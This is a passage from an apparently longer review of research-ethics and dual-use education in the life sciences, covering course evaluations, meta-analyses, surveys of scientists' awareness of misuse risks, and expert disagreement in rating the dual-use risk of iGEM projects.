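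Seeking help needs the most care here, because describing the problem to a colleague would reveal the discovery. The reviewer can instead ask the editor, who already knows what the manuscript contains, whether she should withdraw. A student who had only memorised "seek help" could easily break the confidence she was trying to protect.

The US National Academies describe a current course built on these strategies. Students spend little time in lectures and most of it on role play, individual reflection, short quizzes, discussion in pairs and written cases. They take home a handout with questions to ask themselves for each strategy. DuBois and colleagues doubt that a short course can instil values, but they think people can learn strategies and then apply them to very different problems, from animal care to privacy. Showing that the strategies transfer in this way requires evidence from outside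 the classroom.

### How a test scores an answer

DuBois and colleagues also wrote a test of whether people use the strategies. One case concerns a psychologist who studies how television violence affects schoolchildren and needs DNA samples from them. She worries that a detailed consent form will put parents off. The person taking the test sees six possible responses and picks the two that he or she would be most likely to choose in real life. Three of the six are good, such as asking colleagues who have recruited for similar studies how they deal with the problem. The other three are bad, such as telling parents that the study is about television and playing down the violence. (In this case the discreet choice is to tell the parents more.)

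Each form of the test has 16 questions. Test-takers pick two responses to each question and earn a point only if both are good. The scoring is this strict because someone picking two responses at random would include at least one good response 80% of the time, but two good ones only 20% of the time.

An older test, the ethical decision-making measure by Michael Mumford and colleagues, is much longer, with 50 choices among 200 options and more than 8,000 words to read. Mumford and colleagues also ask people for the best responses, whereas DuBois and colleagues ask them to predict their own. Asking for predictions seems better, since people often know the best answer but don't expect to act on it. However, a prediction is still a written answer rather than observed behavior.

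DuBois and colleagues gave both forms of their test to 300 researchers and trainees with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, who averaged 26.4 points out of 32. About two thirds of them belonged to a high-scoring group that averaged 28.9, so a course could hardly raise their scores. Native English speakers averaged 27.0 and everyone else 23.2. That gap is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is larger than the improvement from a typical workplace course, even though the test uses deliberately simple English. The score probably reflects language or culture in part, because it seems unlikely that researchers who grew up with another language are much worse at professional decisions.

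Excessive caution also lowers scores very little. A person who consults colleagues, checks the rules and questions her own motives before every decision would score very well, even if she also hesitated to share harmless results. A course that raises scores may therefore have made people worry more readily without making them better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones.

### What the meta-analyses found

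Alison Antes and colleagues published an early meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences in 2009. Stand-alone courses did better than ethics lessons inside other courses. Courses also tended to do better when their own instructors evaluated them. Perhaps researchers who study ethics teaching are good at it, but they may also have chosen tests that suited their own lessons.

Watts and colleagues followed in 2017 with a review of 66 studies, which covered 106 courses and 10,069 participants. The largest effect was on knowledge, at 0.78, compared with 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. Courses shorter than eight hours had larger effects (0.61) than courses of 16 hours or more (0.39). This is not a good reason to shorten courses, because evaluators of short courses probably tested knowledge more often, and evaluators of long ones judgement. Since knowledge is easier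 to raise, averaging over all outcomes would make the short courses look better by comparison.

Another 2017 analysis, of an equally large set of courses, compared online and face-to-face teaching. Online teaching worked best when it kept to rules and compliance, while lessons on how to think through a problem worked best face to face. Courses that combined the two formats had the largest effects overall.

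A 2022 meta-analysis is more useful for questions about discretion because it separates five outcomes, but it is narrower, covering only courses about research. It pools 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, using a version of *d* with a small correction for sample size.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 28 |
| Attitude | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 6 |
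| Sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 13 |
| Judgement | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 23 |
| Behaviour | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.03 | 5 |

The effect on judgement would put the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. It falls to 0.33 standard deviations after a correction for disappointing results that researchers may never have published. If real, this is still a worthwhile improvement for a course that may last only a few hours.

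The figure for sensitivity is harder to interpret. Van Loon and colleagues find that in some tests classed as measuring sensitivity, people rate how acceptable a named practice is, which points out the problem to them.

The figure for behaviour is the highest in the table, but it rests on only five effects and 121 participants. The analysts also defined behaviour broadly, as actual or planned conduct, and included measures of moral courage and of confidence in one's own ability to act well. *Building capacity in translational research ethics among early-stage investigators*, a 2026 report on a pilot course for clinicians who do research, found that participants' confidence in noticing, reasoning about and acting on ethical problems rose on all three self-ratings after the course. The rise in confidence about acting would count as a change in behaviour under the broad definition, although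 nobody observed what the clinicians did. Confidence may even do harm if it stops people from asking for advice.

### Which courses helped

The strongest finding of the 2022 meta-analysis is that students learn more when a course makes them imagine facing a problem themselves. The analysts sorted courses into three types. Theoretical courses contained no practical problems. In deliberative courses, students discussed concrete cases but not the emotions and pressures that lead people to act wrongly. Practical courses covered both, for instance through role play, an interactive novel, or personal assessment followed by coaching.

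Practical courses improved judgement by 0.63 on average, and deliberative ones by 0.13, which is not clearly different from zero. Practical courses also had the largest effect on knowledge (1.01, against about 0.5 for the other two types). In a survey of 99 people who teach research integrity in Europe, however, half thought that discussing cases was the best method. A seminar on the reviewer's dilemma might do little good if students only agree that she must respect confidentiality. It might do more if each student had to say what they would do on finding that a rival was about to publish first.

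Courses in which students applied guidelines raised knowledge by 0.81, compared with 0.43 where teachers mentioned guidelines only briefly, but there was no sign that guidelines helped judgement. The analysts suggest that students put less effort into a problem when they receive the answer first, or resent having someone else's conclusions imposed on them. If that is right, an employer who wants good decisions in cases that no rule settles should let staff struggle with some of those cases before giving them the policy.

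Students gained less knowledge in mandatory courses than in voluntary ones, perhaps because volunteers are keener. A mixture of individual and group work was associated with larger gains in attitude, sensitivity and behaviour, while individual study alone was best for knowledge. Neither longer courses nor more cases clearly improved judgement. The apparent advantage of combining online and face-to-face teaching disappeared, although very few courses had combined them.

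Most of these findings are fragile. The analysts chose their statistical models from hundreds they had tried, and the one for judgement explained 98% of the variation among just 23 effects. With that many attempts and so few results, some models will fit well by luck. For example, the model implied that each additional teaching method reduced gains in judgement. But the simple averages fell from 0.74 for courses with one to three methods to 0.07 for four to six, then rose to 0.60 for seven to nine, a pattern that would be hard to predict.

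The advantage of practical courses is more believable because it appeared in the simple averages and remained when the analysts left out individual studies. But nobody assigned teachers or students to these courses at random, so keen teachers may account for part of the advantage. Students who have just spent a week acting out dramatic cases may also do better on a test made of such cases.

### How much of the gain is real

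The Leuven lectures were an ordinary course evaluated with a comparison group. Researchers there surveyed more than 1,000 doctoral students just before the session, just after it and three months later. They did the same with 419 master's students who attended unrelated lectures instead.

The doctoral students' knowledge scores rose from 3.83 to 4.27 out of 6. The master's students' scores also rose, from 3.59 to 3.75, without any teaching on research integrity. More than a third of the doctoral students' apparent gain therefore came from something other than the course, most likely from seeing the questions a second time. After three months, the two groups no longer differed in how much their knowledge or attitudes had improved.

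On a scale from 5 to 15, the doctoral students' self-reported behaviour improved from 10.94 to 11.30, while that of the comparison group of master's students fell from 9.39 to 8.20. Most of the difference comes from the master's students' fall, and only 30% of them completed all three questionnaires. The groups did not differ on a second set of questions, such as whether the student had made a data management plan. The researchers put more weight on the finding that 93% of doctoral students who answered the final questionnaire had since talked to somebody about research integrity. That may be a real benefit, but only about half of the original group answered, and there were no untrained doctoral students to compare them with.

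Most evaluations lack even this protection. Van Loon and colleagues found 162 articles that evaluated a course or presented a test for doing so, and 69% of them used tests that nobody had described as validated. Presumably, a teacher had typically written a questionnaire for one course. This is a reasonable way to improve next year's course, but it gives a poor estimate of what such courses achieve in general. None of the 15 better-documented tests came with evidence that a person would get a similar score some weeks later without training, and nobody had checked any of their scores against an outside criterion such as real conduct.

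Tests that closely follow the lessons also make courses look better. DuBois and colleagues wrote each good response in their test to illustrate a SMART strategy. A student fresh from a SMART course can recognise "ask colleagues who have done this before" as the kind of answer her teacher wanted. DuBois and colleagues argue that people should find it hard to fake a good result, because scores were unrelated to a general tendency to give flattering answers (a correlation of −0.02). However, the 300 researchers they tested had not come straight from a course that taught the strategies, so recent students might still score well by recognising the answers they were taught.

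The Defining Issues Test, from James Rest's research group, is an independent test of whether people give more weight to moral principles than to self-interest and convention when they think about general dilemmas. In the 2022 meta-analysis, no study that used it found a significant improvement, even where the same course had large effects on other tests. One research team left its Defining Issues results out of the published statistics because they were not significant, which will have made the average for judgement look slightly better than it was. The courses therefore improve answers to questions about research but don't make people better at moral problems in general. A defender of the courses could fairly say that this is too much to expect of a short course on research, because general moral reasoning develops over years.

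The most sceptical summary comes from Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence. Its 2016 review of ways to prevent research misconduct, which van Loon and colleagues quote, found very low-quality evidence that training had some effect on attitudes, and minimal or short-lived effects on knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with an average effect on knowledge of 0.64. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because evaluators usually test students immediately before and after a course and rarely test them again later.

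Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2010 study of existing courses by Antes and colleagues as evidence that such courses can have negative as well as positive effects. An evaluation of one short course, summarised in the Embassy of Good Science's *Effectiveness of a responsible conduct of research course*, found no significant improvement in ethical decision-making or in attitudes to the training. A carefully designed course taught by an enthusiastic expert may well improve judgement on paper by 0.4 or more, but the typical compulsory course probably achieves much less.

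### Six months later

An early study suggested that the effects of sensemaking training last. The training's developers tested 59 doctoral students in the biological and social sciences before the course, after it and at a follow-up. The students' ethical decision-making improved considerably, and the improvement was still present at the follow-up. However, the study was small and compared the students only with their own earlier results.

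*Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) describes a larger attempt, with three successive cohorts of doctoral students in biology and biomedicine. The first cohort, of 109 students, took an existing course in professional decision-making. The next two, totaling 195 students, took a version revised to be more culturally inclusive and scored higher on decision-making. Since the researchers compared different years and did not assign courses at random, stronger students in the later cohorts could also explain the difference.

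The second part of the study was a randomized experiment on transfer. The researchers randomly assigned students in the two later cohorts to either a control group or monthly exercises for five months after the course. In each exercise, students identified a recent professional challenge, described what they had done about it, and stated how they intended to use the strategies in future. The exercises were similar to what an employer would do to reinforce a lesson, but they did not increase the students' self-reported use of the strategies.

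The failure is informative because self-reports should, if anything, have favoured the exercises, since students who are reminded every month to use a strategy have good reason to say they use it. The exercises may also have made them more honest about how rarely they did. The researchers interviewed 11 students, and most said the exercises had made them more reflective and deliberate. They may be right, but people often like training that has no measurable effect on them.

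One more hopeful result was that students with low scores before the course were still doing better six months after it. These are the people an employer would most like to reach, and they have the most room to improve. But low scorers, like employees sent on a course after a bad lapse, tend to improve somewhat even without training. In the study by DuBois and colleagues, scores on the two forms of the test correlated at 0.70. On a test like that, people who scored one standard deviation below average the first time would average only 0.7 below it the second time, which looks like a gain of 0.3. To find out how much the course added, the researchers would have needed low-scoring students who did not take it.

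The effects of shorter training fade quickly. Relias Media's *Interventions Aim to Promote Ethical Research Practices* reports on a one-hour session for graduate students about questionable research practices. A week later, the students judged these practices more harshly than before, but after a month their opinions had partly reverted. Donald Sacco, a psychologist who worked on the study, hopes that several sessions would have a lasting effect. The five monthly exercises for the doctoral students don't support this, although they were reminders rather than new lessons.

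Hofmann, Thoresen and Holm (2023) looked at a much longer period in *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*. They compared 94 researchers who had received doctorates from the University of Oslo's medical faculty in 2019 with first-year doctoral candidates, and concluded that research integrity attitudes and behaviors are hard to change. The study did not isolate the effect of any course, but if years of doctoral training change attitudes so little, a few hours of teaching are unlikely to change them much.

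### Conduct outside the classroom

Ethics teaching can change what people do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues randomly assigned university students to classes on the ethics of eating meat and then looked at what they ate at a local restaurant. According to *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication*, students ate less meat after the classes, and a second randomised trial gave the same result. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers did not rely on what students said about themselves.

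The result's implications for discretion are less clear. The classes were about one specific choice, which students faced again whenever they bought lunch, with the menu to remind them. The virologist may go months without an awkward question, and nothing at the dinner table will remind her of the course. She also has to recognise the question when it comes, which is harder than recognising meat on a menu. The trials do refute the idea that ethics classes only teach people to talk about ethics. They suggest that a course on discretion would have the best chance of working if it dealt with particular situations that staff meet every week.

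*Can Online Academic Integrity Instruction Affect University Students' Perceptions* describes a natural experiment in New Zealand that supports the same conclusion. A compulsory online course on academic honesty, separate from students' other classes, seemed to change neither their views nor their behaviour. Earlier studies had found less cheating after similar lessons inside a particular class. The researchers' explanation is that students in the earlier studies applied the lessons in the class where they learned them, while those in New Zealand had to apply them in all their other classes. Employees who take an annual online course on confidentiality likewise have to apply it outside the course, in their daily work.

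Surveys of scientists can't easily fill the gap. *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research* reports that researchers who had taken ethics courses had better attitudes, but notes that studies of ethics education and actual misconduct have had mixed results. Such surveys rely on people to report their own misconduct, and someone who has taken a course may report more of it because they are better at recognising that an old habit counts.

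Records of ordinary work are a better source. *Fostering open science and responsible research practices* describes an online course at a Brazilian university. Its evaluators gave participants a questionnaire and also looked up how many outputs each had placed on a public research platform. The evaluation had no control group, but it shows that evaluators can sometimes easily count what researchers do. Discretion produces fewer public records. An employer could check whether staff sent a confidential file to the right people, or asked for a review before posting a result, but would rarely learn what they said in private conversations.

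Another problem is that the tests contain little about dangerous information. Six of the 15 tests that van Loon and colleagues examined in detail had questions on privacy and confidentiality. Most of these were about the correct procedure, and none were about when a researcher might be justified in breaking a confidence. One test included a question about a scientist who discovers that her findings could cause serious harm she never intended. No test covered ethical concerns about new biotechnology. The virologist could get full marks on nearly all of them without considering whether somebody might misuse her results.

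## Seeing the danger in one's own research: dual-use education

Teachers of dual-use education want life scientists to ask whether someone could use their well-meant work to do serious harm, a question that tests of responsible conduct mostly leave out. Dual-use research has good aims, but its results allow such misuse. The US government reserves the narrower term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science research that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

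In 2018, Svenja Vinke and Irina Rais belonged to a student team in iGEM, an international competition in genetic engineering. Their project was to break down electronic waste. According to iGEM's *Dual-Use Research Workshops* (2021), they realised that someone might use the same process to damage electronics people rely on, such as a car's navigation system. When the team started wondering about this risk, they came across the narrower term by accident, and they were upset that nobody had taught them about it.

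### What a scientist has to notice and do

The danger in one's own research is hard to notice. An employee who gets a phishing email can look for the attacker's mistakes, but a scientist's own project has no attacker, and she has probably spent years thinking about the good it could do. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes researchers at a US pharmaceutical company who built AI models to predict whether potential drugs were toxic. They had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, yet they had not considered that such models could help someone create chemical or biological weapons until they were invited to speak about it at a security conference.

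People who handle dangerous microbes are reminded of the risks more often than other researchers. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on a Swiss initiative in which scientists who worked with agents such as influenza said they already considered security when designing experiments. Participants from most other fields thought awareness was low among their colleagues and students, and even among biosafety officers and managers. But research can produce dangerous results without involving a pathogen. As examples, other scientists have pointed to computer models of how viruses work, studies of how the body regulates its immune system, and gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population by themselves.

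A scientist who sees a danger in her research has to decide whether to change anything. She can choose a different experiment, and *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* says she should consider whether another approach would bring similar benefits at less risk. Later, she can leave details out of a talk or paper, or be more careful about whom she tells.

It is easier to change a research project early. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, asked researchers at a prestigious US university how burdensome it would be to address the risk of releasing dangerous information at different stages of a project. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer rose from 2.39 for design to 2.64 for data collection and 3.29 for writing and publication. Only about 33 people answered, but the trend makes sense. The virologist at dinner can only choose what to say, but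 two years earlier she might have found a safer way to study the same virus.

### Formats and duties

Some courses are single seminars. In autumn 2006, for example, the US Department of Energy held sessions at nine of its national laboratories on dual-use research, codes of conduct and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues (2008) surveyed staff at the laboratories two years later for *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*, and 26 of the 32 who stated a preference wanted any future training online. They may have preferred it more for its convenience than its results, since employees in the phishing trials quickly closed their online lessons.

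In team-based learning, students prepare at home, answer quiz questions alone and then again as a group, and spend most of the class on a case. Each group has to agree on an answer and defend it, so students can't as easily just sit and listen. EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, offers teachers fictional cases of different lengths for a responsible-conduct course or a separate workshop (EBRC, 2025). Using fictional cases also means teachers don't have to tell students which real experiments would be worth misusing.

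Scientists in the United States now have a stronger duty to spot dangerous research, but apparently no right to be taught how to do it. A government policy of July 2026 appears to cover all pathogens instead of a fixed list, and bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), researchers and universities must themselves identify any work that might produce a seriously harmful agent, and weigh its risks and benefits, before they apply for a grant. An independent board reviews projects that may involve the banned kinds of experiment, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose access to new federal life-science funding for five years.

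The article mentions no requirement to train anyone, so a duty to teach would have to come from the guidance that agencies had 120 days to publish. Training would be useful because the policy is hard to interpret. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. If he cannot tell what the policy will restrict, a new postdoc is unlikely to work it out without help.

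The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, is also revising its biosafety rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending rules that now cover genetic engineering to all biohazards and strengthening the committees that apply them at each institution. The proposal was still a draft when the comment period ended in October. It is mainly about the safe handling of biological material, so even a strict version might leave dangerous information to other rules.

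Internationally, governments have mostly encouraged this teaching and left others to provide it. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* lists calls for action from the G8, the European Union and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention. After about two decades of such talks, *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion* (Millett, Dando and Shang, 2024) still describes awareness as low and the efforts as fragmented, with courses that differ widely in focus, format and content.

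### How many scientists get any training

Greene and colleagues provide the most detailed recent figures. In early 2022 they invited 347 people to take part and analysed answers from 127 who directly manipulated DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. To keep the survey short, they randomly assigned 105 of these people to questions about only one of three risks: a laboratory accident, deliberate misuse of biological material, or the release of information that helps someone do harm. (The other 22 answered a different set of questions.)

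| | Laboratory accident | Deliberate misuse | Information release |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 35 | 37 | 33 |
| Had formal training on it | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Accepted some unofficial responsibility | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Faculty who considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Postdocs, students and staff who did so | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |

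The groups are so small that the percentages are imprecise. Seven percent of 33 people is two or three, and the true share at this university could easily be 2% or 20%. But the gap between training on accidents and training on information is much too large to be due to chance.

In a survey by Greene and colleagues, almost everyone accepted some responsibility for the information that their work releases. That is easy to say, and the count includes people who only slightly agreed. Most respondents below faculty rank said that they had never or almost never considered the release of dangerous information with their own laboratory, which was less often than they thought a typical scientist in their field should.

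A course may not be enough to change this. Most people had received training on accidents, yet 15 of the 19 postdocs, students and staff still thought about them less often than they believed a scientist should. Their work environment also gave them little encouragement. Only seven participants thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks, and most laboratories never or almost never discussed misuse or information release at their meetings.

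The researchers may also have had little to worry about. Of 91 who answered, 71 thought their laboratory could do little or no harm, and almost all worked at the lower levels of biological containment. Greene and colleagues reply that people who have not been taught the subject and rarely think about it may underestimate the danger. Both points seem fair, but the survey cannot show which researchers were right about their own work, because nobody checked the projects.

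Younger scientists elsewhere seem to be no better prepared. After their experience at iGEM, Vinke and Rais surveyed 192 people at 74 universities in 29 countries and tested a workshop with teams in the competition. In *The Dual-Use Education Gap*, Vinke, Rais and Millett (2022) conclude that universities have so far failed to build dual-use research into their teaching. In the Swiss initiative, graduate students said the subject had not come up in their education, even where scientific integrity and biosafety had. The National Academies' *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) had already found that teaching reached only some students, technicians and faculty, and that few of the established courses used research on how people learn.

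### Scientists who changed what they did

Some scientists do act on worries about misuse. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* describes a 2007 survey of life scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Of the 1,744 people who answered a question about this, 260 (15%) said they had changed how they did or managed research because they feared someone might use it for bioterrorism.

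The most common change, made by 156 people (9%), was to limit conversations about their research. Seventy-two had decided against working with particular people, and 69 had dropped an experiment or project. Changes to publications were less common; 38 people had modified a manuscript, and 24 had decided not to submit one.

Most of the committee behind the survey had expected fewer changes, and so had people who worked on the subject. In an informal poll at a biosecurity forum in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 attendees guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken steps to protect dual-use research. The guess was far too low, perhaps because outsiders can see when a scientist withdraws a paper but not when one cuts a conversation short.

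The 15% figure is probably too high for life scientists in general. The National Academies had invited 10,000 people, and those who were already concerned had more reason to reply. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly, but the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of working life scientists could legally do so at the time. If nobody who did not answer the question had changed anything, the figure among those invited would be 2.6%.

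The survey's most useful result for teachers is that 38% of respondents who considered their own current research dual-use had made a change, against 11% of those who did not. This fits the idea that people act once they see the danger in their own work. But a generally cautious person may be more likely both to call her work dual-use and to keep quiet about it, and someone who works with regulated pathogens has rules and colleagues to remind her of the danger. Also, 62% of those who saw dual-use potential in their research had changed nothing, though many of them may have been right if the risk was remote.

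Not every change is an improvement. A few respondents wrote comments that treated foreign students and researchers in general as a threat, which the committee found disturbing. A respondent like this who refuses to work with a colleague because of her nationality counts in the survey as someone who took precautions. In signal detection terms, he may only have lowered his threshold for suspecting danger, without getting better at recognizing it.

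### What happens after a course

The survey that followed the Department of Energy seminars is one of the few attempts to find out whether dual-use teaching changes conduct. Burkbank and colleagues received usable answers from 47 people, of whom 27 had attended. Thirty-six of the 47 had made no changes in the previous two years in response to concerns about bioterrorism. Of the 11 who had, eight limited their conversations, five modified a conference presentation and four modified a manuscript.

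Three of those 11 credited training by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which had run the seminars. Three credited new guidelines, and another three their own reading. Even if all three who credited the training had attended the seminars, only one attendee in nine would have changed anything because of them. The seminars may have done more to start conversations. Thirty-two respondents had discussed dual-use research or codes of conduct with managers, researchers or biosafety committees, and ten of them gave the training as a reason.

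These people were not typical scientists. Nearly 40% had served on a biosafety committee and 89% knew of the Biological Weapons Convention, so the seminars may have taught many of them little. Burkbank and colleagues, some of whom worked at the laboratory that ran the seminars, conclude that education is valuable for raising awareness and equipping scientists to manage risk, not for changing what they research or publish. That may be true, but their survey is not evidence for it because nobody measured awareness before the seminars.

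The survey also suggests that awareness is not enough. Of the 41 respondents who had reviewed manuscripts for journals, three had felt that one contained something that could threaten national security, but none of them contacted the editor.

*Education and Security* (Mancini, 2016), a doctoral thesis on teaching about deliberately spread disease, looks more closely at what students learn. Mancini evaluates projects, a number of which he had worked on himself, at Kirkpatrick's four levels, but he plans the evaluation backwards. A teacher starts with the result she wants, such as a lower chance that someone steals a pathogen or misuses a finding, then works out what behaviour would bring it about, and finally what her students need to learn.

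Students liked the courses, but a test before and after one set of seminars showed no improvement. The 453 students had to pick the one false statement about laboratory biosecurity, the protection of dangerous material from theft and misuse. Before the seminars 47% chose correctly, and afterwards 44% did. The small fall is not worrying, since more students left the question blank the second time. Yet 56% of the same students said they had learned about dual-use, misuse and security issues. Mancini points out that the seminars took place in different countries and languages and aimed mainly to raise awareness, so a question about definitions may have been a poor test of them.

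Another project, which ran seminars at six European universities, seemed to get better results. Afterwards, 88% of students could say what "dual-use" means in the life sciences. Students from the two seminars with more active learning, including team-based learning, did considerably better on this question than those from the four that relied more on lectures. This agrees with the findings on practical teaching in responsible-conduct courses, but the project did not assign students to formats at random or test them beforehand.

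The same students were also asked whether any research they studied could raise a dual-use issue, a question much closer to the purpose of dual-use education. Only about a quarter said yes. Most of them may have learned the definition without being able to apply it, or they may have been right, because plenty of biology is harmless. Mancini notes that the question shows whether a student has considered the matter but not whether the answer is correct.

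A professor whom Mancini interviewed described the same gap. Her students could define dual-use research and retell the example from class, but she doubted this would be enough if they met a real case. She blamed herself, since she tested students on unfamiliar cases in the rest of her course but had too few examples on this topic to both train and test them. In a master's course on neuroscience, 20 of 25 students chose to write about their country's position on the weapons treaties rather than about a case of possible misuse and how to prevent it.

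Some teachers reported changes in behaviour. One said that students who used to see no ethical problems in research projects now raised many. Another had heard colleagues complain that students had become too aware and kept asking how the laboratory disposed of its waste. These reports are encouraging, but the teachers were judging the effects of courses they believed in, and several of the examples concern everyday laboratory safety. Mancini himself describes the observations of behaviour as scarce.

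### Why awareness is what gets measured

Evaluators settle for measuring awareness partly because students are hard to trace after a course, but mainly because dangerous results seem to be rare. *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* points out that US spending on biodefence research grew enormously after 2001, yet people kept citing the same short list of worrying experiments. Suppose one student in a thousand will ever face a serious decision about such results. To observe ten of these decisions in each group, an evaluator would have to follow 10,000 trained students and 10,000 untrained ones, perhaps for decades.

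When the decision does come, there may be no evidence of it. A scientist who considers a risk, correctly decides that it is negligible and publishes in full looks the same as one who never thought about it, and a scientist who drops an idea at the planning stage produces nothing that others can examine. The AAAS survey could count such changes only because scientists reported them, and self-reports are weak evidence of what a course has achieved.

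Mancini's professors also raised the difficulty that a student may know what to do and still give way when a senior colleague tells her not to bother. An evaluator who found no change in her behaviour might then conclude that the course had taught her nothing, when she had learned the lesson but lacked the standing to act on it.

An evaluator could improve on a definition quiz by giving trained and untrained students short plans for projects in their own fields, asking for general comments, and counting how many students mention possible misuse without being prompted. Some of the plans should be harmless, so that students who mention misuse every time do not get full marks. Marking the answers would be difficult because experts disagree widely about which biological research has dual-use potential.

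### The case for teaching it all the same

The best argument for dual-use education is that people cannot judge a risk they have never heard of. This argument is weaker for phishing training, because most office workers already know that some emails are fraudulent and another lesson adds little. Many life scientists have apparently never asked themselves whether their work could help someone do harm, and a short introduction might be enough to make them ask. The drug researchers needed only an invitation to a conference to start asking, and they then published a warning to their colleagues.

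Vinke and Rais, however, noticed the danger in their project before they had heard of dual-use research, so a course is not the only way to learn to see such dangers. The drug researchers are also a favourable example, since scientists who were unconcerned by a similar invitation would not have written about it. Issues in Science and Technology argues that better training is not enough, because scientists' social setting also needs attention. The career pressures that Greene and colleagues found support this. But a department can both teach students about misuse and discuss it at laboratory meetings, and an introduction takes so little effort that it would be worthwhile even if it helped only a few people.

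Dual-use education should do more than raise awareness. Greene and colleagues recommend telling scientists exactly whom to contact when they see a possible danger, and making sure they feel safe doing so. This might have helped the three reviewers who never contacted an editor. Greene and colleagues also suggest showing scientists that most of their colleagues feel responsible for these risks too, which might make the subject less awkward to raise.

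With a checklist, researchers would then have less to remember. *Dual-Use Quickscan* describes a web-based tool that researchers can use to assess their own projects' potential for misuse. Greene and colleagues expect most projects to pass easily, leaving only a small fraction that need closer attention. Like the warning above a suspicious email, a checklist prompts people when they have a decision to make, but only if they open it. Greene and colleagues therefore suggest building such lists into software that laboratories already use, so that it can send reminders. The best time for a reminder is probably while the project is still being planned, when the researcher has least to lose by changing it.

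## Judging how dangerous a piece of information is

A scientist who has noticed that somebody might misuse her results still has to judge how serious the danger is. She may withhold something useful if she overrates it, or publish something harmful if she underrates it. To teach her to judge well, a teacher needs experts whose judgement is worth copying, or at least some way of telling her when she is wrong, and both are hard to find for information hazards.

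### Eighteen experts and four projects

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students to assess four projects from past iGEM competitions. The students had recently taken part in iGEM themselves. Between 8 and 11 of the reviewers assessed each project. Each participant read four to eight pages about a project and answered questions, adapted from a US government guide, about what harm it could do, how likely that was, and what good might come of it. They then rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and said which of eight measures they would recommend, such as more training, tighter control of communications, or stopping the project.

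On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The researchers had expected experts to agree with one another more than students did, because experts share a body of knowledge, but found no sign of this (p = 0.51). With so few experts, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. The experts disagreed even more about the field as a whole. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology research could be "of concern" under the government's definition ranged from 3% to 100%, a wider spread than the students'.

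Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed, on average, on about 60% of the possible measures, or roughly five of the eight. The average expert recommended 2.4 of the eight, or about 30%. Two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree almost as often, 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), mostly because they would leave the same boxes blank. The experts agreed 81% of the time about whether to modify or stop a project, since few wanted to do either. On the other six measures they agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins.

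Working through the government's questions did not significantly change the students' average rating (p = 0.83). They rated each project after reading about it and again after answering the questions. Some students may have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs, and people tend to stick to a rating they have just given. Still, if the questions had corrected a common mistake, the average should have shifted. The experts gave only one rating, so it is unknown whether the questions would have changed their minds.

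Reviewers probably disagree less in practice than the study's participants did. All four projects were borderline. None would have needed a formal review under US policy, and iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous work. Experts would presumably agree more about a harmless yeast or a deadly virus, though reviewers need good judgement mainly for the cases in between. The participants also worked alone and could not question the scientists, and several complained that they had too little information.

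A more basic problem is that nobody knows the right ratings. If one expert rates a project 1 and another rates it 4, either could be an excellent judge. Because the experts' ratings conflict, they cannot all be right, and a student who learned by copying one expert might learn the wrong ratings.

### What a committee of five can miss

Committees usually make these decisions, and a group can draw on knowledge that no single member has. But a small committee may by chance contain nobody who holds a fairly common view. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project called "Insect vectors" recommended stopping it, and one of eight recommended stopping a project involving psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug. (The researchers counted people who thought that the team should "seriously consider" stopping.)

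The US policy of 2024 required review committees to have at least five members. Suppose a university picks five reviewers at random from a large population with the same opinions as these eight. Each reviewer has a 6 in 8 chance of not wanting to stop the insect project, so the chance that none of the five wants to stop it is (6/8)⁵, or 24%. For the psilocybin project it is (7/8)⁵, or 51%. (The online text of the article misprints these fractions, but its percentages are correct.)

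By the same reasoning, about 10% of such committees would begin with a majority in favour of stopping the insect project. Two universities could therefore both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions about the same experiment. Discussion might bring the committees closer together, since members would share what they know, but a group that already agrees tends to become more certain as it talks. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer recommend that members first think in private and then all state their views before anyone argues, which takes almost no extra effort.

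The percentages are rough because they are based on eight people. If 10% of all reviewers would stop the insect project, 59% of committees would have no member who would object. If 40% would stop it, 8% of committees would have none. In either case, some committees would not hear an objection that many reviewers share.

### What the reviewers disagree about

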